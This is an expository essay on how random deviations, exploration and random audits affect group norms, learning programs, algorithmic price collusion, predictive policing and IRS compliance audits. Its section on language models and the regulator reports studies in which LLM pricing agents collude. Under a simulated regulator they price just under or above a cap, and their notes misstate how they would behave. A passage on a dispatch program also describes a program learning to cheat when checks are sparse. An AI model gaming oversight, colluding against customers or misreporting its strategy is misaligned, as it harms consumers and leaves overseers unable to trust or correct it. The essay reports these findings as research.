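An overseer that added random deviations to unsettle such a group could therefore do harm. If the group already followed X, a 10% deviation rate would move it to Y within about three months and then keep it there for decades. Lower rates would be safer for a group at X but useless for one at Y. The long waits also limit what the theory can predict, since few institutions last 1,000 years. Over any realistic period, a group with rare deviations will probably stay at the equilibrium its history led it to.

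A coordinated push works much better. The overseer could choose seven agents by lot and order them all to follow X on the same day. The group would earn 4.7 less than usual that day, but the other three agents would then have reason to switch. Once they did, the group would earn 10 more than usual every day. As in a crackdown, the overseer has to push the group past the tipping point and can then stop.

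### Noise that depends on where the group is

The prediction in favor of Y assumes that agents deviate equally often under both norms. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, dropped that assumption, using the same game with every payoff doubled. Suppose the chance of a deviation is ε near Y and ε<sup>*a*</sup> near X. The chance of six deviations from Y is then roughly proportional to ε<sup>6</sup>, and the chance of four from X to ε<sup>4*a*</sup>. If *a* is greater than 3/2, leaving X is less likely than leaving Y, and the group spends most of its time at X. In this game, if agents deviate 5% of the time at Y, this happens once they deviate less than about 1.1% of the time at X.

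Bergin and Lipman proved that this holds very generally. Noise can be made to favor any long-run outcome that was possible without it, by choosing how the small rates of deviation vary between situations. To change the prediction for very rare deviations, the rate at X has to shrink faster than the rate at Y, so keeping it at a fixed fraction of the rate at Y, such as half, is not enough.

It is unclear whether agents left to themselves would deviate less at X than at Y. Bergin and Lipman suggest that they might, because people have little reason to experiment when they already earn the most they can. But an agent that deviates alone loses 3 at Y and only 2 at X, so agents who take more care to avoid larger losses would deviate less at Y. Van Damme and Weibull built a model of this kind, and *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) reports that mistakes in that model are rarer in the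 risk-dominant equilibrium. An overseer that controls the noise doesn't have to guess how agents would behave, because it can require experiments while the group follows Y and stop them as soon as the group follows X.

That control may be weaker when agents deal only with their neighbors. In *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi proved that for any given pattern of noise, the risk-dominant equilibrium still wins in such groups if they are large enough. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each deals with the two beside it. Y is the better reply if even one neighbor follows it, so when one agent deviates from X, both its neighbors switch the next day, their other neighbors the day after, and so on around the ring. With ten agents, half of them then follow Y on any given day, and a second deviation can bring in the rest. Leaving Y takes deviations by at least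 half the group, however large it is. At a 1% deviation rate, someone in a ring of ten deviates about every ten days, so the ring would leave X within weeks instead of after 1,400 years.

### Noisy bots in a coloring game

A little noise can help a stuck group when nobody in it can see the whole problem. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for a game played on networks of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colors and could change it at any time. The group had five minutes to make sure no two connected players had the same color, and earned more for finishing sooner. Players saw only their direct neighbors' colors, so a group could get stuck with a conflict that no single player could fix by changing color.

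In most sessions, programs (bots) replaced three of the players. The bots chose the color that reduced conflicts with their neighbors, except that in some sessions they picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had many connections, few, or a random position. In the well-connected positions the results were:

| Bots | Effect on the group |
|---|---|
| No random choices | No significant improvement; people became less random and got stuck in conflicts |
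| 10% random choices | 17 of 20 groups finished, in a median time of 103 seconds |
| 30% random choices | No significant improvement; the noise unsettled the whole network |

Without bots, 20 of 30 groups finished, and the median time was 232 seconds. The slightly noisy bots also reduced conflicts between people who had no connection to a bot. They worked about as well as assigning three positions fixed colors from a known solution in advance. The benefits were similar in a further experiment in which people knew that some players were bots.

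Only one of the nine combinations of noise and position did better than the all-human groups. Its *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, was 0.015. If the nine comparisons were independent and no bots had any effect, at least one result this strong would appear about 13% of the time. A joint test of all the conditions also found a difference, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the finding that 10% noise is better than 0% or 30% needs to be replicated. The game also ended as soon as a group solved it, so noise could not undo a solution. In the example with two norms, by contrast, agents who kept choosing at random would eventually push the group out of X.

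### Learners that stop too soon

A learning program can get stuck on its own, without a group. The dispatch program, for example, stopped making honest shipments after recording −5 on its only one. Honest shipments now earn 15 each, so four more would raise the program's running average for honesty above the 10 it gets from cheating.

A common remedy is ε-greedy exploration. The program picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the best estimate. Designers usually let ε shrink as the program learns, for instance as

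ε = *e*<sup>−β*t*</sup>

where *t* counts the shipments so far and β sets how fast exploration fades. With two actions, half the random choices are honest. If β is 0.2, the program makes about three honest shipments before exploration dies out, one short of the number it needs. If β is 0.02, it makes about 25 and almost certainly finds the bonus. Settling on an inferior action because exploration ended too early is known as premature convergence.

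The same random choices can teach an honest program to cheat. If the overseer checks only 15% of boxes, cheating earns 2.5 on average without the bonus. A program that has always been honest has no record of this, but a few random violations would probably reveal it. The overseer would also lose 20 for each of these violations it missed. An overseer that controls the program should therefore limit the random draw to actions it would be willing to see repeated.

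### Pricing programs that learn high prices

Economists have studied this problem most closely in programs that set prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms, each with a program that chose among 15 prices. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the long-run profit, *Q*, from each price in each situation. After each round, a program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

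new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit this round + δ × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here α sets the speed of learning and δ sets the weight given to future profit. A situation was the pair of prices in the previous round, so each program had 225 situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. Each program began by choosing prices entirely at random, then explored less and less.

Across a wide range of settings, the programs ended up with 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over competing firms. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

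For a competition authority, this is lock-in. Customers pay too much, neither program gains by changing alone, and the law generally targets agreements, which the programs haven't made. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some evidence from real markets. In research on German petrol stations with a single local competitor, margins rose once both stations used pricing software, but not when only one did. Such data usually can't show how the software kept prices high.

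### A cartel or a mistake

High prices can have two causes, which need different remedies. Suppose two firms can each make a product for 1 and customers will pay up to 2. If both charge 2, they split the market and each earns 0.5 a round. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns nearly 1. If its rival would not react, undercutting is more profitable, and a pricing program that stays at 2 has failed to learn this. If the rival would respond by selling at cost for two rounds, the undercutter would gain nearly 0.5 now and lose 0.5 in each of those rounds, so a program with a discount factor of δ = 0.95 does better by staying at 2. Economists use the word "collusion" only for this second case.

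*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) argues that many findings of apparent collusion between pricing programs result from imperfect learning. The paper analyzes programs without memory, which can't retaliate because they have no record of a rival's actions. These programs did not settle on cooperation if they explored at a constant rate forever. If exploration faded too fast, they could keep setting high prices because they wrongly estimated that those prices earned more. In simulations of programs with a one-round memory, cooperation fell as the exploration rate at the end of learning was raised from 0.1% to 10%. More sophisticated learning methods did not produce the apparent collusion, and one of them consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed. A firm that still chose Q-learning might be doing so to keep prices high.

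The earlier team accepted part of this criticism. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) compared random exploration with optimistic initialization in a market like the one above, with a cost of 1 and a top price of 2. Optimistic initialization starts every estimate too high, so a program tries each price until poor results lower its estimate. Programs without memory settled well above cost when they used this method. When they explored at random, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

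Random exploration did not eliminate high prices in every case, though. When programs remembered the last round and cared enough about the future, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits, and they retaliated when Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price. In the 2020 simulations, profits even tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and learning persistent. A program that tries everything can discover undercutting, but it can also discover that undercutting brings retaliation. Exploration therefore corrects a mistake but may strengthen a real cartel. (The two teams varied exploration differently. In the 2020 simulations it always faded to nothing eventually, which may explain part of the apparent conflict.)

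Researchers still disagree about whether the programs learn to retaliate against price cuts. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishments to programs experimenting at the same time and adjusting slowly, with neither causing the other. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) used a simplified market in which the strategies could be interpreted, and found that Q-learning programs did learn to punish price cuts. The most successful programs repeated what had worked and switched after a bad result.

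*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that prices alone can't show whether firms are colluding, because collusion depends on how a firm would react to a price cut that never happens. A perturbation can reveal that reaction. For example, a shopping platform could choose a seller at random, pay for a temporary discount on that seller's product, and watch whether rival sellers retaliate. If they don't, more exploration might bring prices down, but if they do, the authority has to make the retaliation less effective.

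### Breaking up high prices

A platform can do that by changing which sellers its customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that steer customers towards cheaper sellers. In theory, these rules can benefit consumers greatly even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In simulations with learning programs, the gains sometimes required rules that also used past prices and treated sellers unequally. Suppose a platform kept a seller prominent for several rounds after a price cut. Undercutting would then earn more, and rivals would find it harder to punish the seller by taking the customers back. This rule works by changing the payoffs and doesn't depend on a random draw.

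Other remedies act on the learning program. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) adds a penalty to the program's learning rule that guarantees a collusive equilibrium based on threats cannot remain a stable end point. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a simpler penalty for charging more than the market average. When it was large enough, this penalty reduced collusion almost to zero in simulations. Both penalties require access to the program, or at least to its rewards. Idowu and colleagues also warn that developers could escape sanctions on a particular program by releasing a slightly altered copy.

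An authority might instead disturb the signals that programs use to coordinate. Idowu and colleagues cite container shipping companies that publicly announced future price increases. The European Commission made them stop announcing increases they were not bound to make, which left each company less certain of what the others would do.

But programs can coordinate without announcements, because every price carries information. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues against a complete ban on this implicit communication, because learning programs need some of it to respond sensibly to one another.

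Noise may be a less drastic option. In the simulations of *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Q-learning programs colluded less when they did not update their prices in step. The paper suggests that adding random delays to the updates could therefore reduce collusion. Programs without memory collude less because they can no longer move together to prices that benefit both. However, delays also make prices respond more slowly to changes in supply or demand.

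### Language models and the regulator

Firms can now hand pricing to a general-purpose language model instead of a program that learns from scratch. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that models given innocuous instructions quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions could raise or lower prices considerably.

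Collusion also depends on the number and variety of sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents raised prices by 22%, three by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. When the researchers paired language models with Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level because the programs could not interpret the models' attempts to cooperate. Mixing types of agent could therefore break up a cartel without adding noise, although firms that noticed this would have reason to choose the same type as their rivals.

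Direct oversight gave less consistent results. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez's study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, put three models in a repeated game between two sellers. A simulated regulator recorded the sellers' prices, asked for one revision, or vetoed prices.

| Model | Response to oversight |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The veto brought prices to the competitive level |
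| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | The request for revision moved prices past the competitive level |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Prices stayed too high under every form of oversight |

The models' notes also differed in how they treated the regulator's price cap. GPT-5.4 mini treated the cap as a hard limit and priced just below it, while DeepSeek treated it as a target to exceed. Claude described the lower price as something it had discovered about the market. A regulator reading any of these notes could misjudge what a model would do after the cap was removed.

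Anto and Vazquez compared the models' private notes, their public justifications and a form on which they disclosed their strategies. The form was the clearest source, but none was reliable. An overseer would do better to test how each model responds to an intervention than to assume that what worked on one model will work on another. The study did not test random checks, so it can't show whether a hidden or varying cap would have stopped GPT-5.4 mini from pricing just under the limit.

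### Exploring in live systems

Exploration has downsides even when it works. Once the dispatch program has learned that honesty earns 15 and cheating 10, choosing randomly on 10% of shipments reduces its earnings by an average of 0.25 a shipment. That loss is reasonable if it lets the program notice when conditions change. But a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day, explores in 1% of them, and causes a serious accident in one of every 1,000 random actions would cause an average of one serious accident a day.

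Exploration can also take a long time. In one mid-range setting, Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs chose many of their early prices at random and needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Calvano and colleagues also note that one program's experiments make it harder for its rival to learn, because the rival can't distinguish a random price from a change of strategy. More exploration by every program can therefore slow learning for all of them.

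Simulation avoids most of these problems. A program can make its worst mistakes where they harm nobody, and the developer can remove dangerous actions before deploying the program. The developer can also test whether noise would move a group towards the better norm or the worse one, a shift that is hard to reverse in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin found through simulations that a regulator may be able to produce good outcomes by intervening while the programs are still learning.

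But firms can use simulation too. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* cites experiments in which programs that began with pre-trained strategies reached high prices much sooner than earlier programs had. A regulator that watches only the live market might never see the programs learn to keep prices high, so it has reason to test them before firms use them.

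A simulator also contains only what its designers put into it. The dispatch program would find the new customer bonus in simulation only if somebody had already included it, and that person could have corrected the estimate directly. To discover something nobody knew, the program has to try real shipments. The overseer can keep the risk low by testing the program in simulation first, then allowing live experiments only with reversible actions, on a few shipments at a time. In a group with two norms, the overseer would also need to keep the number of simultaneous experiments well below the tipping point, unless it wants the whole group to switch norms.

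## Random checks as a source of information for the overseer

An overseer can get stuck with a wrong estimate, as the dispatch program did when it stopped making honest shipments. The overseer learns about violations mostly by checking for them, so if it checks only where it expects them, it learns almost nothing about everywhere else.

### Two districts with the same violation rate

Suppose agents ship boxes from two districts, North and South, and 10% of the boxes in each are short. The overseer first opens 100 boxes in each district and happens to find 12 short ones in the North and 8 in the South. It then switches to targeted audits, meaning checks aimed at cases that look suspicious, and sends every inspector to the district with more recorded violations. After another 1,000 checks, all in the North, the count is about 112 to 8. The growing gap seems to confirm that the North is the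 problem, even though both districts have the same rate of short boxes.

Dividing by the number of checks helps only partly. The North's estimated rate is now 10.2%, which corrects the overseer's early overestimate. The South's estimated rate is still 8%, and it would stay there even if actual violations rose to 30%, because nobody opens any more boxes in the South.

Now suppose the overseer draws a tenth of its checks by lot from all shipments, half of which come from each district. Of the next 1,000 checks, about 50 will be random checks in the South and about 50 will be random checks in the North, and each group will find about 5 violations. Samples this small can't establish that the two rates are equal, since chance could easily produce 3 or 8 violations instead of 5. But if the South's rate rose to 30%, the random checks there would find about 15 violations, which the overseer would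 notice. Even if the North really were worse, with a rate of 12% against 8%, moving 50 checks to the South would reduce detections by only about two per 1,000 checks.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, and the crimes they find there feed into the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that holds a red ball for each crime recorded in one area and a black ball for each crime in another. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes into the urn.

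When the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends only on the starting counts and the luck of the early draws, so more data never shows that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with 12 red balls and 8 black ones, the red area ends up with 60% of the patrols on average, give or take 11 percentage points. If it starts with one ball of each color, every possible split is equally likely.

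When the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the second area. Police who wanted only to catch as many offenders as possible might accept that, since each patrol finds slightly more crime there. Ensign and colleagues instead wanted patrols in proportion to crime, which would give the second area about 52%. But even police who wanted only to catch the most offenders would be worse off if the rates later switched, because with no patrols in the first area they would not notice.

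The researchers also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. When they compared the two neighborhoods with the most recorded incidents, one should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share in the simulation rose to 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported, which in the model do not depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some of the records. If officers go to one area 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. With a crime rate of λ in both, the areas then contribute equally:

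0.9 × λ × 0.1 = 0.1 × λ × 0.9

In the simulations, this correction moved the patrols to roughly the right proportions without any change to the prediction software. It works only if officers sometimes visit both areas, since there is nothing to reweight from a place they never go. It also assumes that the records reflect true crime rates, but crime reporting varies by neighborhood and type of offense.

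### Tax audits chosen by lot

For about 30 years, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, in which auditors examined every line of a random sample of returns, so that the agency did not rely only on its own suspicions. The IRS used the results to measure compliance, to write formulas that select suspicious returns for ordinary audits, and to decide where to assign its staff. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, wrote in *Taxpayer Compliance Measurement* that it knew of no other data that would let the IRS target its audits as effectively.

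The burden on taxpayers was heavy because even those with perfect returns had to justify every line. According to GAO's *1994 Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program*, the IRS proposed a smaller program in 1991 after critics called the existing one too costly, too intrusive and too slow. The IRS planned to audit 26,000 returns for tax year 1992 instead of 54,000, and to stop examining every line. GAO objected in *Tax Administration* (1993) that these changes would leave gaps in the data and make detailed estimates less precise. The cut in sample size widens the margin of error by about 44%, which matters most for small groups of taxpayers.

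GAO, in *Tax Compliance* (1994), also argued that random audits reduce the total burden to the extent that they keep compliant people out of other audits. Suppose half of 50,000 random audits fall on people with correct returns. If the IRS carries out a million other audits a year, better formulas would make up for those 25,000 audits by lowering the share of correct returns among the million by 2.5 percentage points. (The real break-even point would be higher, since a line-by-line audit takes more out of a taxpayer than an ordinary one.)

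The IRS then changed course and planned its most comprehensive round ever, covering about 153,000 individuals and businesses, to begin in November 1995. On October 23 it postponed the round indefinitely. The official reason was the budget, but GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996) also describes considerable pressure from Congress, taxpayer groups and paid tax preparers to cancel the round because of its cost and burden.

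Its successor, the National Research Program, is designed to measure compliance about as thoroughly with less cost and intrusion. The IRS audits about 15,000 returns a year for the program, although that number has been falling. It selects returns at random within groups defined by income and tax credits, sampling high earners at a higher rate, and then weights the results to represent all taxpayers.

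### Collecting tax and measuring it at once

The IRS keeps these research audits separate from the ordinary audits it uses to recover money. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the agency to test whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes.

Their method sorts returns into groups by predicted risk and draws more heavily from the riskier groups, but leaves every group some chance of selection. It then corrects for the unequal odds. Suppose 900 returns look safe and understate tax by $100 on average, while 100 look risky and understate it by $2,000. The true average is $290. If the authority audits ten returns from each group, the average across the 20 audits is $1,050, which is far too high. But each audited safe return represents 90 safe returns and each audited risky one represents ten risky returns,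 so weighting the results by those numbers brings the average back to $290.

Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on research audits from 2006 to 2014, selecting 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. They used a computer model to predict which returns would yield the most, and updated it with each year's audit results after a delay.

| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Average error in estimated underpayment | Typical spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
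|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted yield only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted yield, with a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted draw from risk groups | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Pure targeting recovered the most money but gave a badly biased estimate of overall underpayment. Making a tenth of the selections random cut that bias by more than half and reduced revenue by about 5%. The weighted draw removed almost all of the bias but made the estimate much less stable, because one large error on a return that looked safe can count for dozens of returns. An authority that needs a reliable figure every year might therefore prefer to keep some separate random audits.

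The test is also limited because it used returns already on file, so taxpayers could not react to the selection rule. In practice, taxpayers who worked out what made a return look safe would have reason to make theirs look that way. Auditing some of the safe-looking returns would give the authority a way to detect this.

### Evasion that random audits miss

How much an overseer learns from a random check depends on the quality of the check. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2021) analyzed 105,167 research audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that people across most of the income distribution failed to report about 4–5% of their income, but that the top 0.01% of earners failed to report only 0.6%.

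The IRS's ordinary audits found far more unpaid tax among the richest taxpayers than its random audits indicated, which contradicts the explanation that these taxpayers are simply more honest. The ordinary audits covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and showed that unpaid tax was at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed, even if everyone not audited owed nothing more. The random audits, which were supposed to represent the entire group, put the figure below 0.05%.

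Random audits mostly missed evasion through foreign accounts and through private businesses whose owners pay the tax on the profits personally. Research auditors had examined the foreign-account reporting of 98 people who later admitted to hidden offshore assets through an amnesty program, and had flagged fewer than five of them. When auditors examined a business owner's return, they usually did not check whether the business had reported its income correctly. When the IRS directly audited a random sample of one type of these businesses, it found that they had left out about 20% of their net income.

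Based on the random audits alone, the top 1% of earners account for 11.4% of all unreported income. Guyton and colleagues estimate that including the hidden kinds of evasion would raise that share by 9 to 33 percentage points. The range is wide because it depends on assumptions about evasion that few audits have observed. Guyton and colleagues stress that the problem lay in the audit procedures of the time, not in random selection itself. The business audits support this view because they were random too.

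Targeted audits can miss the same evasion that random research audits miss, because a formula trained on research audits that rarely find anything on the richest returns will tend to rate those returns as safe. An overseer can guard against this by having specialists examine a few randomly chosen cases much more deeply, following the money through every company and account. A hundred such audits may reveal more about hidden evasion than several thousand ordinary ones, although they would give a less precise estimate of simple mistakes.

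### Inspectors who already know where to look

An overseer also gives up more by checking at random when its suspicions are accurate. In Gujarat, India, researchers worked with the state pollution regulator on an experiment that assigned 481 industrial plants to extra inspections and left 479 for comparison. According to J-PAL, each of the 481 would receive at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three inspections a year. The regulator could not choose where the extra inspections went.

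*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that added random inspections of industrial plants. Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits.

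The experiment changed both the number of inspections and who chose them, so the researchers used a model of the regulator's decisions to separate the two effects. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. If that ratio held for small changes, replacing 5% of chosen inspections with random ones would make the reduction about 3% smaller.

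Replacing some targeted inspections with random ones may still be worthwhile, because Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about how much individual plants polluted. It chose plants much better than a lottery would have, but it could have chosen better still, and a plant that gets less than one visit a year could become much dirtier before anybody noticed. The Gujarat results are a strong argument against making most inspections random. They are a weaker argument against making a small share random, because an overseer would use that share mainly to improve its later choices.

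### How the need for data sustains vigilance

Checking a small random share is useful only if the overseer keeps doing it, and checks that rarely find anything are an obvious target for cuts. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an overseer with a lasting reason to continue. In the model, risk switches at random between high and low, as when a new tax dodge spreads and the authority later closes the loophole. Agents can commit violations only when the risk is high. The overseer can't observe the risk directly and learns that it is high only by catching a violation.

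Suppose the risk is high half the time and each phase lasts a month on average. During high-risk periods, agents commit four violations a month, each of which costs the overseer 1 if it goes undetected. Full monitoring catches all of them and costs 1.5 a month. It pays for itself when the chance of high risk is above

1.5 / 4 = 37.5%

An overseer that ignores its data always assumes the long-run risk of 50%, so it monitors fully all the time, at a cost of 1.5 a month. A short-sighted overseer uses its data but considers only the immediate benefit of each check. It monitors fully after catching a violation, and its estimate of the risk falls while it finds nothing. When the estimate reaches 37.5%, it cuts monitoring to about 27% of full intensity. At that intensity, finding nothing lowers the estimate exactly as much as the chance that the risk has risen again raises it.

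The second overseer does no better than the first. At an estimate of 37.5%, monitoring and not monitoring both cost 1.5 a month, so cutting back saves nothing. The overseer could save money only by recognizing times when the risk was lower than that, but it cuts back on monitoring before it can identify them. Reports from witnesses or victims would change this result because they provide information even when the overseer isn't checking.

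A far-sighted overseer does better by monitoring fully even when its estimate is somewhat below 37.5%. Each check then brings a short-term loss on average, but a catch would alert the overseer to a high-risk period. Exploration in a learning program involves the same tradeoff.

An overseer's wish for data can also deter violations, partly replacing a formal commitment to monitor. When agents respond to the monitoring they expect, the first two overseers face Tsebelis's paradox, in which heavier penalties don't reduce violations. The far-sighted overseer monitors more than the immediate benefit justifies. If opportunities for violation are frequent enough, agents therefore violate less often than they would under the short-sighted overseer, and heavier penalties reduce violations further.

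This advantage depends on the overseer keeping its history of catches private. If agents see the same history, they can adjust their behavior to each change in the overseer's estimate, and Che and colleagues show that all three overseers then do equally well. An authority that publishes its findings immediately may therefore gain accountability but lose some deterrence. The result is purely theoretical, and an agency with an annual budget and a target for detected violations may behave more like the short-sighted overseer.

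### Equal odds and unequal burdens

Random selection can also be a way to be fair, but people disagree about what fairness requires. *Democratic Accountability and Tax Enforcement* (Blank and Osofsky, 2024) quotes a GAO finding that the IRS has not defined fairness for audit selection in a way that would support its mission.

One possible definition of fairness is that neither prejudice nor distorted records should affect who gets picked. An unbiased random draw meets that standard. In the example with two districts, drawing from all shipments gives every agent the same odds of being checked, while the targeted rule checks only agents in the North, who are no worse than those in the South. The National Research Program meets the standard only within each group of taxpayers, because it deliberately samples some groups more heavily than others.

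Another definition is that people who do the same thing should be treated the same way. Suppose two taxpayers each hide $5,000 and a random draw selects only one of them for an audit. That person pays the tax and a penalty, while the other keeps the money. Targeted audits have this problem too, because no authority can audit everyone it suspects, but it can at least point to something on the return that justified the choice. It can't give that kind of reason to someone it picked at random.

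People who did nothing wrong have the strongest complaint. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the IRS, wrote that even fully compliant people in research audits "serve as 'guinea pigs'" to help the agency improve its work. According to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Taxpayer Advocate recommends compensation for some*, they may have to pay for professional help and can suffer emotionally or in reputation. No law allows the IRS to compensate them, and the Advocate recommended changing that.

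In 2008, the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky proposed compensating audited taxpayers. The economists Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff proposed something similar the next year, especially for people selected for exhaustive research audits. The principle is that if the public benefits from the information, the public should pay for it instead of the few people selected. Paying $2,000 to each of 15,000 people would cost $30 million a year, less than a hundredth of one percent of the $441 billion that the IRS estimated people were underpaying.

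Bed Buffalos' *Compensating audited taxpayers* (2009) quotes Peter Pappas, who objected that the IRS could recover the compensation by disallowing more deductions. That risk would be greatest if only people with correct returns got paid, because an auditor could then avoid the payment by finding one small error. A flat payment to everyone selected, from a budget the auditors don't control, would remove that incentive, though some of the money would go to people who had cheated.
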